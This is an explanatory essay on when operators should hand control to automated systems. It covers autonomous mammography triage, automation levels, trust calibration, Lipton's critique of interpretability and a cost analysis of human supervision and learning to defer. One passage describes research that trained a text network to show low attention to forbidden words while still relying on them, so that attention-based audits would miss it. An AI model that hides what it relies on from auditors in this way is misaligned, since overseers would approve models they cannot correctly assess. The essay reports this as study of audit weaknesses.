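# Trust and Transparency as Conditions for Handing Control to Automated Systems

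## Handing control to an automated system

Automation is technology that selects or processes information, makes decisions or controls a process. The operator is the person responsible for a task that such technology could carry out, such as a pilot, a clinician or a developer running a coding agent. An operator hands over control when a system's output takes effect without a person checking it first. In high-stakes work, the operator or their organisation has to decide when that is acceptable.

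Breast cancer screening is a current example. The European standard is for two radiologists to read each mammogram, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. On 2 September 2026, Vara, a Berlin company that makes AI software for reading mammograms, announced that it had received European CE certification, which allows a medical device to be sold, for a mode it calls autonomous triage (Vara, 2026). If the software classifies an examination as clearly normal, the clinic can report it without any radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist reads every other examination. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the certificate covers only organised population screening, not patients with symptoms or diagnostic work.

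Letting software read mammograms without a radiologist is attractive because radiologists are scarce and, according to Vara, around 97% of screening mammograms are normal. Vara's largest study, PRAIM, compared ordinary double reading with double reading in which radiologists had the software's support. It covered 461,818 women, a little over half of whom received AI-supported screening, and Vara funded it, as MedTech Dive noted. The supported readings found more cancers. This is good evidence that the software helps radiologists, but weaker evidence about what happens when no radiologist looks. Vara did not expect screening programmes to adopt the new mode at once, and any rollout depends on national guidelines.

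### Training and accuracy

Engineers build most software of this kind by supervised learning. They collect past examples with the right answers attached, such as mammograms with records of whether each woman turned out to have cancer. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in the pixels of an image and outputs a score, for instance between 0 and 1, for how likely cancer is. The parameters are arbitrary at first, so the scores are too. A training program compares each score with the recorded answer, computes the error, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After many passes over the examples, the scores are close to the recorded answers.

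A large enough model can get its training examples right by memorising them. Engineers therefore set some cases aside before training and measure accuracy as the share of these that the finished model gets right. To count right and wrong answers, someone has to choose a threshold, the score below which a scan counts as normal. Raising the threshold clears more scans, which saves work but misses more cancers.

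A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of errors a program makes. If 97% of held-out mammograms are normal, a program that labelled every scan normal would be 97% accurate on them but miss every cancer.

A model can score well without anyone knowing how it works. Nobody wrote down the rule it applies. The rule is spread across the model's parameters, often millions of them, and an engineer who read them all would not find a line about the shape of a lump. Two models can also reach the same accuracy in different ways. Suppose a hospital sends women with a worrying history to one scanner and everyone else to another. A model could score well there by detecting the faint traces each scanner leaves in its images. The test would not expose this shortcut, because the held-out images come from the same hospital and carry the same traces, but using the model at a clinic with only one scanner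 would.

Vara also acknowledges that performance can drift when software meets new hardware, sites with different workflows, or a changing population, as when screening programmes extend their age range. Its monitoring system, ATMON, tracks equipment, daily performance signals, cancer detection and recall rates at each site. If the figures move outside defined limits, the site goes back to full radiologist reading. Monitoring like this can catch a fall in performance even when nobody knows its cause. However, a cancer on a scan that nobody read may be found only when symptoms appear or at the next screening round, so some of the most serious errors will show up late in the monitoring data.

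### Degrees of control

Control can pass to a machine by degrees. The best-known scale of automation has ten levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised the original in 1978, and in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the version that most researchers now cite. *Chapter 3 Automation* (2003), part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, adopted much the same list. At level 1 the system offers no help. At levels 2 and 3 it lays out the options or narrows them to a few. Most disputes about control arise at the levels above these.

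| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | Software proposes a drug dose, and a doctor decides what to prescribe |
| 5 | Acts once a person approves | A coding agent displays a command and runs it after the developer agrees |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | A server restarts in sixty seconds unless an engineer cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | A bank's fraud filter blocks a payment and then alerts staff |
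| 10 | Acts without human intervention | An airbag inflates in a crash |

At level 5, the system acts only if a person agrees. At level 6, it acts unless a person objects, so an engineer who has stepped away from the desk hands over control without meaning to. From level 7 upwards, the system acts first, and the levels differ in how much it tells the operator. At level 8 it reports only on request, and at level 9 only if its own criteria call for a report. In practice, the boundary is less clear than the table suggests, because a person who approves every request without reading it is only nominally operating at level 5.

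Mammography software has moved up this scale. The tools that companies began selling in the early 2000s mark a region for the radiologist to inspect. The next generation, built on deep learning, also rates how suspicious the finding is. Both leave the reading to the radiologist and belong in the lower half of the scale. Autonomous triage sits near the top for the scans it clears and near the bottom for the rest, where a radiologist still decides. A single product can therefore have very different degrees of control over different cases.

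An automated system can have different degrees of control over different parts of a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished four functions that a designer can automate: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A bedside monitor may gather and analyse a heart signal without human help but leave the choice of treatment entirely to the nurse.

It is harder to assign a level to an AI agent, which is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal through many steps and chooses each step based on the result of the last. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug searches the files, edits some of them, runs the tests and tries again without further requests from the developer. The developer can set a different level for each kind of step, such as letting the agent read files freely, having it report edits afterwards, and requiring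 approval before it deletes data. If the developer reviews only the finished repair, the repair as a whole is at level 5, while the hundreds of steps behind it are at level 7 or higher. Some of those steps, such as sending a message to a customer, may have effects that the final review cannot undo.

Accuracy on single steps is also a poor guide to how a long run will end. If each step is right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and go uncorrected, a run of 100 steps will be free of error only about 37% of the time. Agents do catch and repair some of their own mistakes, so the real figure may be much higher. The ten levels describe who approves a proposed action, but a person who sets an agent to work also gives up much of the choice of which actions to consider.

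### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers on automation distinguish an operator's attitude to a system from how the operator uses it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on psychology, sociology and engineering, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator who could foresee every output of a system, or who stood to lose nothing from a bad one, would not need to trust it.

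Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's output or leaving the system to run. Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this last step, so measuring reliance as if it were trust can give the wrong result. A pilot may trust the autopilot but fly by hand because there is no time to engage it, and an overloaded operator may rely on a system despite having little confidence in it.

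Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a system that would make trust in it deserved. Lee and See equate it with the automation's capability in their diagram of the subject. That is enough for a first definition, although more detailed accounts of trust also cover what a system is for and whose purposes it serves.

Calibration is the match between trust and capability. If a system is right 80 times in 100, an operator who expects it to be right 95 times overtrusts it, and one who expects 60 distrusts it. Trust can also match a system's capability in general but not for a particular function or in a particular week. For example, a radiologist who rightly trusts the software may overtrust it on the morning after the clinic replaces its scanner.

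Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped "disuse". Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

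False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. If a fault is present in one reading out of 1,000, a detector that catches every real fault but also goes off on 1% of healthy readings will sound about eleven times per 1,000 readings, and about ten of those alarms will be false. Operators who learn to ignore the detector are responding sensibly to their experience, but they will probably also ignore it when the fault is real.

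The same paper also uses the term "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without properly considering how it affects the people who must work with it. The person at the controls often did not decide how much control to hand over.

### The claim and its two readings

Many people who write about automated systems hold some version of the view that an operator should hand control to a system only if it is trustworthy and transparent. Transparency is the degree to which people can understand how a system works or what it is doing, and it comes in several kinds. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued that predictive accuracy is not enough in machine learning, but he doubted that transparency is always what is missing.

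The words "only if" make trustworthiness and transparency necessary conditions, but not sufficient ones. Even if a system had both, the law or the wishes of patients could give a hospital good reason to keep a doctor in charge. A clear case in which an operator rightly hands control to a system that lacks one of the two would refute the claim. Such a case is hard to construct for trustworthiness, because the operator would have to be right to depend on a system that did not deserve it. It is easier to construct for transparency, because a system might perform very well while nobody understands how.

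Calling trust and transparency "preconditions" can also mean that operators do in fact withhold control until they have them, a descriptive claim that researchers can test by watching operators at work. The evidence that Lee and See review broadly supports this claim for trust, since people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not, though other pressures also affect what they do. The claim is weaker for transparency because, on their account, trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely in practice. If so, operators regularly hand over control without full understanding, guided by trust instead.

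The other meaning is that operators ought to withhold control until both conditions hold, and a survey of behaviour cannot establish whether they should. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* left the navigation to a system that had failed, and the paper-mill operators refused control to machines that could have helped them. Their choices do not show that the crew was right to rely on the system or that the machines were unfit. Misuse and disuse are terms for cases in which what operators do differs from what they ought to do.

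In its written standards, the FAA recommends enough training for users to "fully understand how the automation functions" within their particular system, and training on when it may be unreliable. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA recommends that automation do no more than suggest a preferred action (level 4).

Applied strictly to medicine, that ceiling would rule out clearing mammograms unread, because of the harm a missed cancer does. A defender of autonomous triage could answer that the same standard permits high levels of automation where uncertainty and risk are low, and that a clearly normal scan is such a case. Whether that is true depends on how often the software misses cancer in scans it classifies as clearly normal. Vara bases its case on seven years of monitoring results and presents ATMON as the continuous human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require of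 high-risk systems. None of that requires a radiologist to understand how the software reaches a result. The recommendation on training would be hard to follow in any case. Instructors can teach pilots the rules a conventional autopilot uses to change modes because engineers wrote them, but a model trained on examples has no such rules to teach.

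## Lipton's argument that accuracy is not enough

By 2016, researchers were offering "interpretable" models for medicine, lending and criminal justice, but few defined the word. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), first a workshop paper, Lipton asked what people wanted from such models and sorted the proposals into two families. Transparency concerns how a model works. A post-hoc explanation gives further information about an output, such as a list of similar past cases, without necessarily showing how the model produced it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) published a revised version in 2018. Both versions deal with supervised learning, so they apply more directly to mammography software than to coding agents.

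### From a demand to an objective

Lipton's argument starts from how engineers score a model. The usual measures, such as accuracy, use only the model's predictions and the true answers, so people can compute them even for a completely opaque model. Lipton had already concluded from this in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a 2015 post for the website KDnuggets, that interpretability must be something other than accuracy.

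The next premise is that people still ask for interpretability. A hospital that wants its model to be interpretable as well as accurate wants something beyond predictions that match the true answers. Lipton infers that the hospital has some objective that the accuracy score does not measure.

This inference does not always hold, and Lipton words it cautiously. People can ask for an explanation out of habit or because they dislike a new method, and in those cases there may be no further objective to find. The strength of the argument therefore depends on cases in which someone can name what the score omits.

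Hiring is one such case. An employer wants a model that picks productive staff and behaves ethically and legally, but nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics or legality. The revised paper adds that the reasons for a decision can matter in themselves. The same rejection may be lawful if it rests on a candidate's qualifications but unlawful if it rests on race. Hiring is therefore one of the strongest cases for transparency, because the employer needs to know something about how the model reached its answer.

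In predictive policing, police forces use models to forecast crime and decide where to send officers. Lipton grants that such a model may predict accurately, but doubts that it will account for racial bias in its training data or for its own effects. If officers patrol one district more heavily, they will record more offences there. The next forecast will then rate the district as more dangerous, and the model will appear accurate when tested against the new records.

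### The pneumonia model

Lipton's best-known example comes from a large research project of the mid-1990s, which tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and also safer for them. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project as a graduate student, later described it with Lou and other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

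The most accurate models were neural networks. The researchers compared models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one set of patients, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. On another set, the neural network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

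The project was also testing a program that was less accurate than the networks but learned explicit rules that people could read. One rule stated that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This contradicted medical knowledge, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If doctors had used the rule to decide who needed a hospital bed, they would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

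As with the mammography model that relies on scanner traces, a test on held-out records would not have exposed the fault. A model with the rule corrected would probably have scored slightly worse.

The team inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule, though nobody had found it inside them, because the networks had trained on similar records and were better at picking up patterns. The researchers knew of possible repairs, such as retraining without the asthma patients or deleting the asthma entry from every record. Deleting the entry might not have been enough, since a network could have recovered part of the pattern from related facts such as wheezing. The team rejected the networks mainly because it could not tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive care, for example, the networks might have recommended sending them home too. The project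 went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets. It covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died, and recorded 46 facts about each. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which gives each patient a risk score of this form:

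score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve fitted to one fact xⱼ, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of facts, such as age and cancer. The model adds these terms to get a score, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability of death. Because the terms are separate, a doctor can inspect the one for asthma on its own. If it were −0.5, it would cut the predicted risk of an otherwise average patient from about 10% to about 6%.

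This model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read. It learned the asthma pattern again, but the researchers could remove it by deleting one term. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. The 1990s project had not recognised either of these two patterns, although it also had readable models. A transparent model makes such faults easier to find, but someone still has to look for them and know enough medicine to recognise them.

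The curves also do not show causes. The age curve rose suddenly at about 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second might come from doctors treating very old patients differently or might be an artefact of the model.

Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on what people use the model for. In slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana described the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but unsafe for decisions about treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, whereas a doctor has to decide what care to give. Caruana told the *North Carolina Medical Journal* in 2024 that every model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for its intended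 use. This is an expert's generalisation, but it suggests that the asthma rule was not an isolated case.

Lipton also uses the case to argue that acting on a model's predictions can remove the conditions that made it accurate. If doctors had followed the prediction, asthma patients would have received less care, more of them would have died, and the model would have been wrong about them.

### What trust might mean

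The pneumonia researchers did not trust the neural networks. Lipton separates several things that such a statement could mean.

Lipton argues that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model demonstrates that it is trustworthy, and interpretability would serve no purpose. Trust may also mean feeling comfortable with a model. People may be more comfortable with one they understand, even if understanding it has no practical use, but their comfort is not evidence that the model works.

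When the training task differs from the real one, trust can mean confidence that the model will do the real task well. The pneumonia team withheld this kind of trust, which is close to Lee and See's definition because theirs refers to a person's goals rather than a test score. Finally, trust can mean being comfortable giving a model control, which depends on which cases it gets wrong as well as how many.

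Lipton attributes to others the view that operators need interpretable models before they can trust them. He credits it to "some papers" in the 2016 text and to "some authors" in the revised text, and in both he goes on to ask what trust is. The line most likely to make readers think the view is his own is in the 2016 abstract, where he states that we want models to be "not only good, but interpretable". In the next sentence he objects that the task of interpretation "appears underspecified".

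### What transparency would add

Even if accuracy leaves something out, transparency may not supply it. In the pneumonia case a readable model, the rule learner, helped by revealing a problem in the records that affected other models too. A hospital could in principle use a readable model to inspect its data, correct the records and then deploy an opaque model trained on them. The argument against this, which decided the matter in the 1990s, is that a more accurate network may have learned dangerous patterns that the readable model missed.

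Transparency adds less in predictive policing. An analyst could study every weight in a crime-forecasting model without learning that officers had patrolled some districts more than others, because that is a fact about how the police collected the data. In their December 2023 lecture slides, *"Interpretable" Machine Learning*, Lipton and Chai list the data collection process, the measuring instruments and a theory of the world among the possible ingredients of an interpretation, and add that a model alone is not enough.

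Readable weights can also mislead. In a 2015 post, Lipton imagines a logistic regression model that predicts diabetes. A doctor would expect sugar intake to raise the predicted risk. But if the records also include blood glucose, a much better predictor, the model will shift weight from sugar to glucose. In a model with many overlapping inputs, the weight on sugar could even turn negative. Someone who read the weights as causal effects might then conclude that sugar protects against diabetes.

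A readable rule may also be easier to exploit. The credit-scoring company FICO cites interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. This lowers their debt ratio but does not in itself make them more able to repay a loan.

Lipton also warns that transparency can conflict with better health care. Developers who choose a transparent model to win doctors over might leave patients with worse care later. Some arguments against black boxes would also rule out any model that matched or surpassed people at complex tasks. Lipton advises anyone who gives up predictive power for transparency to check that they are not merely conceding to institutional bias against new methods.

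On one of its datasets, the pneumonia project chose a model with an AUC of 0.77 over a network with an AUC of 0.86. It is hard to say how much this harmed patients, because some of the network's lead may have come from patterns like the asthma one. Caruana argues that hospitals no longer face this choice, since newer readable models are just as accurate. However, the policy Caruana discusses, which would require such models in health care, concerns data in tables. A mammogram is a grid of pixels, and a separate curve for the brightness of each pixel would mean nothing to a radiologist.

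Lipton also warns that a developer who adjusts post-hoc explanations until users like them may end up, deliberately or not, with explanations that are plausible but false. People already give such explanations. He cites research and journalism on admissions decisions that institutions attributed to virtues such as "leadership" or "originality", when the real basis was often racial or gender discrimination.

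The 2023 slides describe an experiment, from a paper Lipton co-wrote, that deliberately produced this kind of deception. Some networks that process text assign an attention weight to each word, and developers had presented these weights as a guide to what a network was using. The researchers chose a set of forbidden words and trained a network to give them low attention. The network still relied on those words, so an auditor who used attention weights to check a hiring model for gendered words could approve a model that depended on them. The slides also claim that most saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an output, reveal nothing about the model without further information.

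Lipton's more recent work is about testing. Abridge's *Pioneering the Gold Standard for AI in Healthcare* lists Lipton as a co-author of a 2024 paper on evaluating AI and a 2025 paper on removing false statements from AI-written clinical notes. Abridge's software drafts such notes from conversations between clinicians and patients. In its February 2026 statement *Building Trusted Healthcare AI*, the company asserts that "transparency builds trust" and describes a feature that links each draft to the source conversation. These are the company's words, not Lipton's. A clinician can use the feature to check a note against what the patient said, but it doesn't show how the model wrote the note.

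### Whether better metrics would be enough

Lipton partly accepts that the answer to an incomplete score is a better score, and suggests that richer performance metrics could narrow the gap for some problems. One method is cost-sensitive learning, which penalises some errors more than others. Suppose that 1,000 mammograms include 10 cancers, and that a clinic counts a missed cancer as 100 times worse than a false alarm. A program that labels every scan normal is 99% accurate but incurs a penalty of 1,000. A program that finds nine of the cancers and raises 50 false alarms is about 95% accurate and incurs a penalty of 150. The second program is clearly better by the clinic's own values, and the clinic can establish this without knowing how either program works.

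The same approach would not have repaired the pneumonia model. The records showed what happened to asthma patients who went to intensive care, but the doctors needed to know what would happen if those patients stayed at home. No method of scoring predictions against the recorded deaths could have shown this. An experiment that sent asthma patients home at random could have, but it would have been unethical. In the abstract of a 2019 talk, *Fairness & Interpretability in Machine Learning and the Dangers of Solutionism*, Lipton wrote more generally that the answers a model trains on are often weak substitutes for what people want, and that supervised learning ignores interventions even though people use its predictions to make decisions.

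Fairness is hard to capture in a metric for a different reason: people struggle to define it precisely. Lipton considers whether reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, might do better. Such a system can learn how its actions affect the world, but it still needs a well-defined number to maximise, and it may do real harm while it experiments.

There are also failures that nobody has thought to measure. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) gives the example of a semi-autonomous car, for which engineers may be unable to list every test needed for safe operation. The paper describes interpretability as a popular fallback in such cases. If a system can explain its reasoning, people can check whether the reasoning is sound. This is probably the best general argument for wanting transparency as well as tests, and it is why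 the pneumonia team gave up its networks. But the argument holds only if the explanation is faithful to what the system does, and post-hoc explanations may not be.

### The comparison with human decision-makers

Another objection is that people are opaque too. Nobody can inspect a doctor's brain and follow the steps to a diagnosis, yet patients accept diagnoses. Lipton concedes much of this in the 2016 paper, noting that humans have none of the kinds of transparency it describes and that people may explain their decisions differently from how they reached them.

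Lipton, in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), replies to those who conclude that explanations do not matter. Lipton points out that every speaker at the conference where the paper was presented could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they had expected it to lead to a trip to California. People give such explanations by drawing on knowledge of how the world works, which a supervised model lacks. Lipton adds that almost everyone who claims that people cannot explain their actions still asks others for their reasons.

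The reply shows that people can offer a kind of explanation that the models cannot, but not that those explanations are accurate. Lipton allows that people lie and that their accounts may be incomplete. He is just as critical of the other side, where researchers often invoke a doctor who refuses to accept an unexplained prediction, but few have asked doctors what they want. This weakens the step in Lipton's own argument from a demand to an objective, because a demand that researchers attribute to doctors is poor evidence of what doctors need. Some demands also can't be met by any explanation method. No technique for interpreting a supervised model could satisfy people who insisted that a lending system understand what a loan is.

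In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued that it is a double standard to demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. They objected to rules like one that a UK House of Lords committee had proposed that year, under which nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless it could fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions, even if this meant delay. They argued that human decision-makers do not meet this standard. Judges give reasons, but research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects them about as much as it affects jurors. Appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible. A loan officer may decide largely on how an applicant looks in the first few seconds.

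They still want algorithms to be scrutinized, but they argue that the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides. In sensitive areas such as medical screening, they want certification and regular performance audits. They think algorithms should explain decisions as people do, for example by naming the factors that counted most. A car insurer's system might tell a customer that they would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of their driving had been at night. In *Explaining machine learning decisions* (2020), Zerilli went on to defend explanations that people can follow even when they are not fully faithful to a network's computations. This is hard to reconcile with Lipton's warning, since an explanation that departs from the computation can also conceal something.

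*The Psychologist*, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported on researchers who concluded that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from less accurate people could harm social welfare. The magazine noted that this conclusion depends heavily on the algorithms being more accurate, which needs clear evidence in each field.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill accepts that human decisions are opaque but denies that this puts them on a par with AI decisions. He argues that human opacity is stable, much the same from person to person, and relatively safe. People have long experience of one another's errors, whereas AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and can fail in ways no person would. A biased manager will usually be biased in familiar ways, but a model may discriminate in a way that is both new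 and hidden. The asthma rule fits this account, since a doctor would be unlikely to infer from the success of intensive care that asthma patients do not need it.

Hill's argument justifies closer scrutiny of machines, but it doesn't establish that this scrutiny requires transparency. Hill allows that the difference might disappear if there were one kind of opaque AI that developed slowly, and people had observed it for a long time and found it as predictable as human beings. A long record of such a system would serve the purpose that Hill now assigns to transparency.

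The debate has since moved towards what an explanation is for. Muralidharan and Savulescu, in *All you need is…. justification* (2026), argue that fairness, trustworthiness and the ability to contest a decision depend less on transparency than on what they call justifiability, an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. The readable pneumonia models were transparent but lacked justifiability. Anyone could see how they arrived at a low risk for a patient with asthma, but they gave a doctor no good reason to send that patient home.

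## Which errors make handing over control costly

Lipton proposed comparing a system's errors with people's to judge whether an operator can comfortably give it control. If a model errs only where people also err, handing over control is not expected to make results worse, because a person would have made the same mistakes. If it errs on cases that people get right, there may always be some advantage in keeping a human supervisor.

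### Two wordings of the condition

In 2016, Lipton described a model that tends to make mistakes in "regions of input space" where humans also make them and is "typically accurate when humans are accurate". In the stricter 2018 revision, the model errs on "only those kinds of inputs" where humans also err, and Lipton infers from this that it is accurate wherever humans are.

The word "only" in the 2018 wording rules out some dangerous models. Suppose a model makes most of its mistakes on blurry scans, which radiologists also find hard, and a few on sharp ones. It could meet the 2016 wording, since it is typically right when radiologists are right. It doesn't meet the 2018 wording, and it shouldn't if the sharp scans it misreads show cancers that any radiologist would have found.

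Even the 2018 wording does not guarantee Lipton's conclusion, because it does not limit how often the model errs on each kind of input. For example, a model might misread only blurry scans, which radiologists sometimes misread too. If the model misreads 50% of them and radiologists misread 5%, handing them over to the model would produce ten times as many mistakes. The conclusion follows if, on every kind of input, the model's error rate is no higher than the human rate. It also follows if the model is right on every case that a person gets right, and this condition is easier to work with because an operator can count cases.

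### Counting the errors

Suppose a person and a machine each work through the same cases, and someone later establishes the right answers. Let b be the number of cases that only the person gets wrong, and c the number that only the machine gets wrong. They also both get some of the same cases wrong. Handing control to the machine reduces total errors when c is smaller than b, that is, when the machine is more accurate.

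Lipton's condition, applied to individual cases, is c = 0. This is much harder to meet than c < b, but it gives a stronger guarantee. If c = 0, the person also gets wrong every case the machine gets wrong, so the machine cannot do worse than the person, no matter which cases matter most. If c is merely smaller than b, the machine might still do worse, because the cases counted in c might be the important ones.

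Researchers cannot calculate c from accuracy figures alone. If the person errs in 100 of 1,000 cases and the machine errs in 60, the person may be wrong in all 60 of the machine's error cases or in none of them, so c could be anything from 0 to 60. Researchers also need the person's answer, the machine's answer and the right answer for each case.

Suppose they find 40 shared errors. Then b = 60 and c = 20. The machine is right in 880 of the 900 cases the person gets right, or about 98%, and the person also makes two-thirds of its mistakes. The machine arguably meets the 2016 wording but fails the strict condition. Handing over control would cut errors from 100 to 60. A supervisor who corrected all 20 machine-only errors and changed nothing else would cut them to 40.

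### What a supervisor adds

A real supervisor catches only a share s of the machine-only errors. The supervisor also overrides the machine in a share f of the cases where the machine was right and the person is wrong. Supervision takes time and money too, which we can express as a number of equivalent errors, k. It beats handing over only if

s·c > f·b + k

If the supervisor in the example catches half of the machine-only errors (s = 0.5) and wrongly overrides 30% of the cases in b (f = 0.3), supervision removes 10 errors and adds 18. The total is 68, which is worse than the 60 from handing over, even with k at zero. At the same rate of wrong overrides, this supervisor would have to catch more than 18 of the 20 machine-only errors to be worth having.

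The result changes if machine-only errors are more serious, for instance because they include cancers that a radiologist would easily have found. The table shows the result if each machine-only error counts ten times as much as any other error.

| Arrangement | Cost if all errors count equally | Cost if machine-only errors count ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 100 | 100 |
| Machine alone | 60 | 240 |
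| Machine with the imperfect supervisor | 68 | 158 |
| Machine with a perfect supervisor | 40 | 40 |

With the tenfold weight on machine-only errors, the machine makes fewer errors than the person but does more than twice the harm. Imperfect supervision now does less harm than the machine alone, but the person alone does the least. In this example, handing over control is best if machine-only errors are less than 1.8 times as harmful as other errors, imperfect supervision is best between 1.8 and 4.2 times, and the person alone is best above 4.2 times. An operator who knows only that the machine is more accurate cannot choose between these arrangements.

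By definition, the person working unaided would get every case in c right, so the amount by which s falls below 1 measures what is lost when they supervise the task instead of doing it. A supervisor sees the machine's answer first, may be busy, and may let the answer stand. Someone with s and f both equal to 1 ignores the machine and does the whole job, while someone with both equal to 0 approves everything.

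In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, the effectiveness of oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A weakness in any of these can lower s. The framework also includes the risks that human intervention introduces, which correspond to f.

The amount of checking also matters, since a reviewer cannot catch errors in outputs they don't check. In *Minimal Oversight* (2026), Azevedo, an independent researcher, derives the smallest share of outputs that a reviewer must check to reach a quality target. If an agent is right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of the errors in the outputs they check, and the target is 80%, the reviewer must check (0.80 − 0.55) / (0.45 × 0.65), or about 85%, of the outputs. The formula leaves out cases where the reviewer replaces a correct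 output with a wrong one, so the real requirement would be higher.

Systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. In the READY evaluation, reported in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), two systems differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points when working alone, but to reach 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other needed 29.6%.

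### Handing over some cases and keeping others

Lipton's condition can hold for part of a task even when it fails for the whole. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5%, and an algorithm working alone had an error rate of 4%. When the researchers gave the algorithm only some of the photographs and divided the doctors' effort among the rest, the rate fell to about 3.5%. The doctors took the photographs on which the algorithm was weakest, and more than one doctor could now review each of them.

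On roughly 40% of the photographs, the algorithm made no errors at all. Raghu and colleagues also considered a planner who regards an algorithm's error as λ times as bad as a doctor's and wants to minimise

λ × (algorithm's errors on the cases it keeps) + (doctors' errors on the rest)

Even a planner with a very large λ need not give every case back to the doctors. If the algorithm makes no errors on some group of cases, handing those cases to it adds nothing to the total, whatever λ is. Letting mammography software clear only the scans it classifies as clearly normal follows the same logic.

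However, a machine that makes no errors in a test may still have a true error rate above zero. If it makes no errors in n randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. After 1,000 cases without an error, that is about 3 in 1,000, or up to 300 errors in 100,000 cleared scans. The weight given to machine errors therefore still matters, and the test has to be large if those errors are serious.

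Someone also has to decide which cases the machine handles. The simplest rule sends a case to a person when the machine's score is near the middle of its range. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argued that this rule ignores the person's accuracy, which may be even lower than the machine's on that case. In their example, a model is very inaccurate at detecting a melanoma that lacks pigment, so it passes such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate, the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

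Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the model to take the person's weaknesses into account. For each case, the model either makes a prediction or passes. If it passes, the person decides, perhaps using information that the model lacks. The training data consist of past cases with the right answer and the person's own decision. When the model predicts, the training program charges it for its own error, and when it passes, for the person's error:

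total loss = Σ [(1 − pᵢ) × model's loss on case i + pᵢ × person's loss on case i]

Here pᵢ is 1 if the model passes on case i and 0 if it predicts. Training the model to reduce this total teaches it to pass where the person is likely to do better. An older method, rejection learning, adds a fixed penalty for every pass. Madras and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent if the person is equally good at every case, but real people are better at some cases than others.

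Learning to defer was tested on data about reoffending and patients' health, with simulated decision-makers in place of people. In one test, the decision-maker was unreliable for one group, such as younger defendants, because each of its decisions about that group was reversed with a probability of 30%. The model learned to pass fewer of that group's cases to the decision-maker. The best combinations of model and decision-maker were more accurate than either alone, even though the decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model.

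Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule when all errors count equally. The model should defer on a case x if

(highest probability of any answer, given x) ≤ (probability that the expert is right, given x)

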